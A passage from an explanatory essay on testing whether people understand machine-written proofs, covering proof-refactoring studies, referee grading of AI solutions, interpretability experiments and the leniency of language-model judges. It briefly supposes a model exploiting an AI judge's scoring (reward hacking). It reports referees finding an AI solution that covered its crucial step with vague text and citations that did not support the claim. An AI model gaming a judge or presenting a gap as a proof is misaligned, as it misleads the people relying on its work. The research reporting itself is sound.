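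The gains were also small. In its best of 16 attempts at each theorem, the model removed an average of 0.33 tactics per proof and added 0.14 independent parts. People had written the original proofs, and many were already concise, especially those from Mathlib. Ahuja and colleagues call their measures proxies and acknowledge that they didn't ask Lean library maintainers which versions they preferred.

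*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has AI models follow the steps that people take when they tidy up a proof, rather than optimise any single measure. The models pick out useful fragments, turn them into more general lemmas, prove these, and rebuild the original proof around them. A separate AI judge then scores the result with a rubric that penalises broad tactics that hide the main idea. On 96 university competition proofs, the average readability score was 4.18, compared with 3.67 when Claude Code rewrote the same proofs using ordinary instructions.

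On another 12 proofs, *Proof-Refactor* cut the word count by 4.5% and the ordinary instructions by 8.3%, but the judge found the longer versions more readable. People who reviewed 28 of the theorems agreed with the judge about which version was better in 75% of cases. So the scores reflect human preferences to some extent, but a model trained to please this judge could exploit cases where people disagree with it.

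*Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026) addresses the reader's experience more directly. Metamath is another language for formal proofs. A short proof can be tiring to read if a fact from line 3 comes up again only on line 90, and a longer one may be easier if each fact appears just before the proof uses it. Finding the best order is hard in general. Karol Pąk, who studied the same problem in the proof assistant Mizar, showed in 2015 that one version of it is NP-hard. Most systems are still designed to improve things that are easier to calculate. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (November 2026), for example, deals with proof length, the computation needed for checking, and compatibility with different versions of Lean.

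These experiments also involved proofs far shorter than the one Alpöge released. One of the longest that Gu and colleagues shortened was a 4,357-line machine-written solution to a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their model cut the number of tokens by 44%. The same percentage reduction would leave the Riemann proof with about nine and a half million lines.

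## Testing whether people can understand and use an answer

A proof with 44% fewer tokens isn't necessarily easier to understand. To find out whether it is, researchers can ask readers to rate it, have experts or a language model grade it, or give readers a task that requires understanding it.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readers rate the answer | Which version they prefer and how confident they feel | Whether they understood it |
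| Experts grade it | Whether it is correct, and what slowed a specialist down | Whether anyone less expert could follow it |
| Readers do a task | Whether they can do that task | Whether they could do a different one |
| A language model grades it | Likely problems in more answers than people could read | Whether people would agree |

### Feeling that you understand

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and answered pointed questions, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found little or no such drop for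 procedures, such as baking biscuits, or for the plots of films.

They suggested several reasons for the difference. People who can see a device's parts may think they already know things they would have to work out by looking at it. They also rarely have to explain how a device works, so they rarely find out that they can't. And it is much clearer what a complete account would include for a recipe than for a device.

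Proofs seem likely to produce the same illusion, though Rozenblit and Keil didn't test them. Readers with the text open can see that each line follows from earlier ones, and usually nobody asks them to give the argument afterwards. Fortnow felt he had checked every step of Håstad's proof until his adviser asked for the intuition.

People judge answers more reliably when they compare two, as mathematicians did when they ranked proofs by how much each explained. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) used comparisons to test Lean versions of proofs from Euclid's *Elements*. In 127 assignments covering 30 propositions, reviewers saw the textbook proof and two anonymous Lean versions. They preferred the new method's version for mathematical transparency in 63% of comparisons. These preferences help a designer choose which version to show people, but they don't show whether anyone could have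 learned the argument from the Lean version, because the reviewers had the textbook proof beside them.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematics, had experts grade the solutions to its second set of problems much as a journal would. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems, each with a human solution of at most eight pages. The systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three referees graded each one without knowing which system had written it. The grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the first two counted as a pass.

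Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Seventeen solutions passed, five as essentially flawless and twelve with minor revisions. Going by the editors' summaries, four of those twelve missed the top grade mainly because of their writing, seven mainly because of missing or incorrect citations, and one because of both.

The complaints about writing were specific. One solution was far too long and used the word "admissible" without defining it. Another called the same quantity "maj" in some places and "m" in others, and needlessly explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. A third had correct details, but its overview of the strategy was misleading at best.

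These grades understate how often the writing was a problem, because the organisers told referees not to grade a comprehensible, correct solution below minor revisions, however badly it was written. Even the five essentially flawless solutions drew complaints. One referee found the arguments in one so "interleaved and unmotivated" that they were hard to check line by line. Another solution followed the human proof's general strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

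Clear writing didn't guarantee a correct proof either. Referees found one solution about matroids, which are abstract versions of linear independence, generally clear and readable. But it replaced its most crucial step with a vague paragraph and citations to important works that didn't support the claim. Someone rating only the clarity might have given it a high mark. Referees often noticed that solutions gave careful detail in the routine parts and very little in the hardest ones.

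Solutions to the third set of problems, in October 2026, received separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that about 30 referees again graded them double-blind. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, but First Proof (2026) reports that a third of its responses had negative average scores for exposition. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that four of its submissions received full marks for exposition. The same system can evidently write one proof well and another badly, so an average over many proofs is weak evidence of how well any one of them is written.

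Expert grading shows what specialists found wrong, but these specialists knew the field and each problem had a fairly short human solution. A proof they could follow with effort might still be too hard for a doctoral student. Experts also don't necessarily reconstruct everything they approve. Two referees might both call a proof correct when only one has worked through the central lemma. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recommends recording which arguments a reader reconstructed, which results they accepted from the literature, and which questions remain open.

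### What a talk would miss

Under Tao's rule, authors must be able to give an expert-level talk on a result before publishing it, which is another form of expert grading. Fortnow's adviser gave him a small version of this test.

In an hour, a speaker can explain the plan of a hundred-page proof and perhaps two of its lemmas. Someone who had learned only a good summary, possibly one written by an AI system, could pass if nobody asked about details the summary left out. The audience might also leave with the kind of confidence that Rozenblit and Keil found unreliable. A good talk also doesn't show that the paper is usable, because an author who understands a proof perfectly can still publish a paper that no one else can read.

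Questions from the audience would catch some of this. If an expert asks which step fails when one assumption is dropped, the speaker has to work out something that may not be in the slides, so giving the talk then requires understanding. The expert could ask a reader the same question.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

One such task is to predict what a model will do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can do this also use the model better. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

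Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms, and the same predicted price. Only the presentation of the model varied from person to person. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and its calculation was either visible or hidden. Since the predictions were identical, any difference in what people did had to come from the presentation.

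In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-fact model with its calculation visible were best at guessing its predictions. But the researchers found no sign that these participants followed the model more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's calculation were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on two unusual apartments, one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

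For example, suppose a model adds $1,000 for each square foot and $300,000 for each bathroom. It values that apartment at $726,000 + $900,000 = $1,626,000. Anyone can do the sum, but doing it doesn't help them see that the price is too high. For that, they have to notice that two extra bathrooms in such a small apartment are probably not worth $600,000.

The result held when the researchers lowered the prices to typical American levels, but not in the third experiment, described in the 2021 version of the paper. There, people gave their own estimate before seeing the model, and the researchers measured how far they then moved towards its prediction:

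weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate).

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. In this experiment, seeing the calculation didn't make people significantly worse at catching mistakes.

The researchers suspected that the visible calculation had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that guessing the model's prediction first had drawn their own estimates towards it. In the fourth experiment they removed the guessing step and gave some participants a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the calculation again missed more mistakes if they got no message, but the difference disappeared among those who did. This fits the distraction explanation and suggests that a visible model doesn't have to make people worse at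 catching mistakes.

The participants were members of the public estimating prices, so the results may not hold for physicists reading an equation. But testing simulatability doesn't show whether readers can notice mistakes, so anyone who needs them to do so has to test that directly.

### Learning a proof with help

In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) set readers a wider range of tasks. Their software links a written proof to a Lean version, so a reader can choose a number and see every step worked out for it. Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with this software and another pair with ordinary written proofs and the Gemini chatbot. They then answered questions without either tool.

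One theorem was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is a perfect square for every integer n. For n = 1, this gives 24 + 1 = 25. In the proof, p is the product of the outer factors, n(n + 3). The product of the inner factors, (n + 1)(n + 2), is then p + 2, so the expression equals p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)².

The students had to say how the theorem might generalise. With the numbers spaced two apart, 1 · 3 · 5 · 7 = 105, and adding 1 gives 106, which isn't a square. Adding 16 gives 121 = 11². If the numbers are r apart, you have to add r⁴. A student who had used the new software wrote that you need to adjust the added constant, while one who had used the chatbot kept the 1. This is a good question for testing understanding because someone could memorise every line of the proof and still keep the 1.

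Students answered four such questions per pair of theorems, averaging 2.59 out of 3 with the new software and 1.67 with the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool students had used preferred the proof descriptions from those who used the software in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other. But the software made no significant difference when students had to put scrambled proof steps in order, so Kambhamettu and colleagues would have found no benefit if they had used only that test.

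The results call for some caution because only sixteen students took part and the proofs were simple. Some of the questions also asked about examples, which the new software is designed to supply. Before answering any questions, the students rated their own success fairly high with both tools, at 6.1 out of 7 for the new software and 5.3 for the chatbot.

Two graders agreed well on how detailed the descriptions were, but less well on understanding and clarity. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.82 for detail, 0.56 for understanding and 0.44 for clarity. A question with a definite answer, such as what to add when the spacing is two, is therefore better evidence of understanding than a grader's impression.

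Kambhamettu and colleagues took the tools away before asking the questions, which matters because help can improve people's answers without teaching them anything. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found, in experiments on mathematical problem-solving, that people who had used AI did worse and persisted less once they had to work alone. A further experiment tested reading comprehension with 201 people. One group could use GPT-5 for five questions and then answered three without it. The other group worked without AI throughout, but had a panel of test-taking tips for the first five questions so that both groups lost an aid before the final three.

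A before-and-after test also needs a comparison group, because people can improve through practice with the test rather than through understanding. The AlphaZero study had no comparison group for its grandmasters.

### Language models as graders

Language models can grade far more answers than experts can, but they may be too lenient. *QEDBench* (2026) compared seven model judges with more than 1,000 hours of human grading of university-level proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated the average score by up to 0.18 and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36. Human graders gave the best proof-writing system an average of 0.91. If the pass mark is 0.7, a judge that adds 0.36 to every score will pass a proof that people scored at 0.4, even though it ranks the proofs in the same order as people do.

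Those models are now old. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) gives human verdicts on each submission alongside those of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, so others can check how newer judges compare.

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, two experts reviewed the errors that an AI judge had reported in proofs of Euclid's propositions. They confirmed 26 and overturned three. In those three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and wrongly counted a case that appeared only in the human proof as missing. The confirmation rate of about 90% is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many errors the judge missed.

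The judge's instructions often include a correct solution for comparison and a marking scheme, as in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). Nobody has either for a theorem that a machine has just proved for the first time. Research-level tests are also small. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built one from First Proof's referee reports, with 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. With only three correct proofs, wrongly rejecting one changes the false-alarm rate by 33 percentage points.

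Most of this research concerns correctness, and the marking rules can exclude clarity. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two sets of rules. Under its olympiad rules, omitting a necessary, non-routine argument is a substantial error. Under its First Proof rules, the same gap can be minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and missing exposition alone doesn't count against the route. Even perfect agreement between a model and experts under the First Proof rules would therefore not show whether a proof is readable.

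Evidence about clarity is scarcer. In the *Proof-Refactor* study, people usually agreed with the AI judge about which version was more readable. Human graders often disagree with each other about clarity, so it is hard to say how much better an AI judge could do. Such a judge is probably good enough to discard the worst drafts before people read the rest.

A language model can also take the reader's place in a task. *SaltBench* (2026) asked a model questions about Lean code written in two ways. When asked whether a given output met the specification, the model scored 100% on both versions, excluding one answer that the researchers couldn't process. On another kind of question, it scored about 97% and 98%. Questions this easy can't show which version is clearer, so researchers need to try their questions on a few readers first.

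### A worked test for a packing formula

Suppose a warehouse company wants to know whether its planners can understand c12, FunSearch's packing formula, which sends each item to the bin with the highest score. The company tests Herrmann and Pallez's explanation that the formula either nearly fills a bin or leaves room for another item.

The readers are 90 planners who have never seen the formula, assigned at random to three groups of 30. All three groups get the table of scores. One group also gets the explanation, another gets a text of the same length that only restates the table in words, and the third gets nothing more. The restated table controls for the possibility that extra text makes people feel they understand without helping them.

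After 20 minutes, the planners rate their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers collect the texts, leave everyone the table, and set three tasks:

- **Predict.** Two bins have 60 and 48 units free, and an item of size 45 arrives. It would leave 15 units in the first, for a score of 0.97, or 3 in the second, for a score of 3. It goes in the second.
- **Find the harmful change.** In one altered table, the score for leaving 10 to 12 units rises from 0.95 to 0.96. This changes nothing, because an empty bin scores 0.99. In another, the score for leaving 13 to 15 units rises from 0.97 to 1.2, so the formula starts leaving gaps that no item can fill.
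- **Adapt.** A supplier starts sending many items of size 10, and each planner may change any of the scores. A planner who understands the formula should stop avoiding gaps of 15 units.

For the last task, a program uses each planner's table to pack the same simulated orders and counts the bins. A table that saves no bins compared with c12 scores 0, and one that saves as many as a specialist's best table scores 100. This way, nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds as if its author understood.

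The main comparison is between the planners who read the explanation and those who read the reworded table, on the adaptation task. Before the test, the researchers decide that the explanation must be worth at least 20 points to justify using it. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups of 30 is about

2 · 25 · √(2/30) ≈ 13 points.

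| Observed gain | Plausible range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8 to 18 | Failure: a gain of 20 is unlikely |
| 10 | −3 to 23 | Undecided: test more planners |
| 35 | 22 to 48 | Success |

The explanation also fails if its readers are clearly worse at finding the harmful change. People who could see the apartment model's calculation were similarly worse at catching its mistakes. Good predictions don't count as success, since readers can make them from the table alone. If the explanation raises the planners' ratings but not their adaptation scores, it has probably given them an illusion of understanding.

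For a machine proof, the test could compare how well doctoral students in the field do with the machine's own text and with a rewritten version. The students would say which step fails without a certain assumption, look for a planted false step, and prove a closely related theorem. Some copies should contain no planted error, so that students who distrust everything gain no advantage. If each student reads one proof in its original form and another in rewritten form, the test needs fewer people.

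But whoever writes the questions has to understand the proof well enough to plant a subtle error and choose a related theorem that the same method can prove. A program can provide the answers for c12. Probably nobody could have written the questions for the Riemann proof in November 2026.
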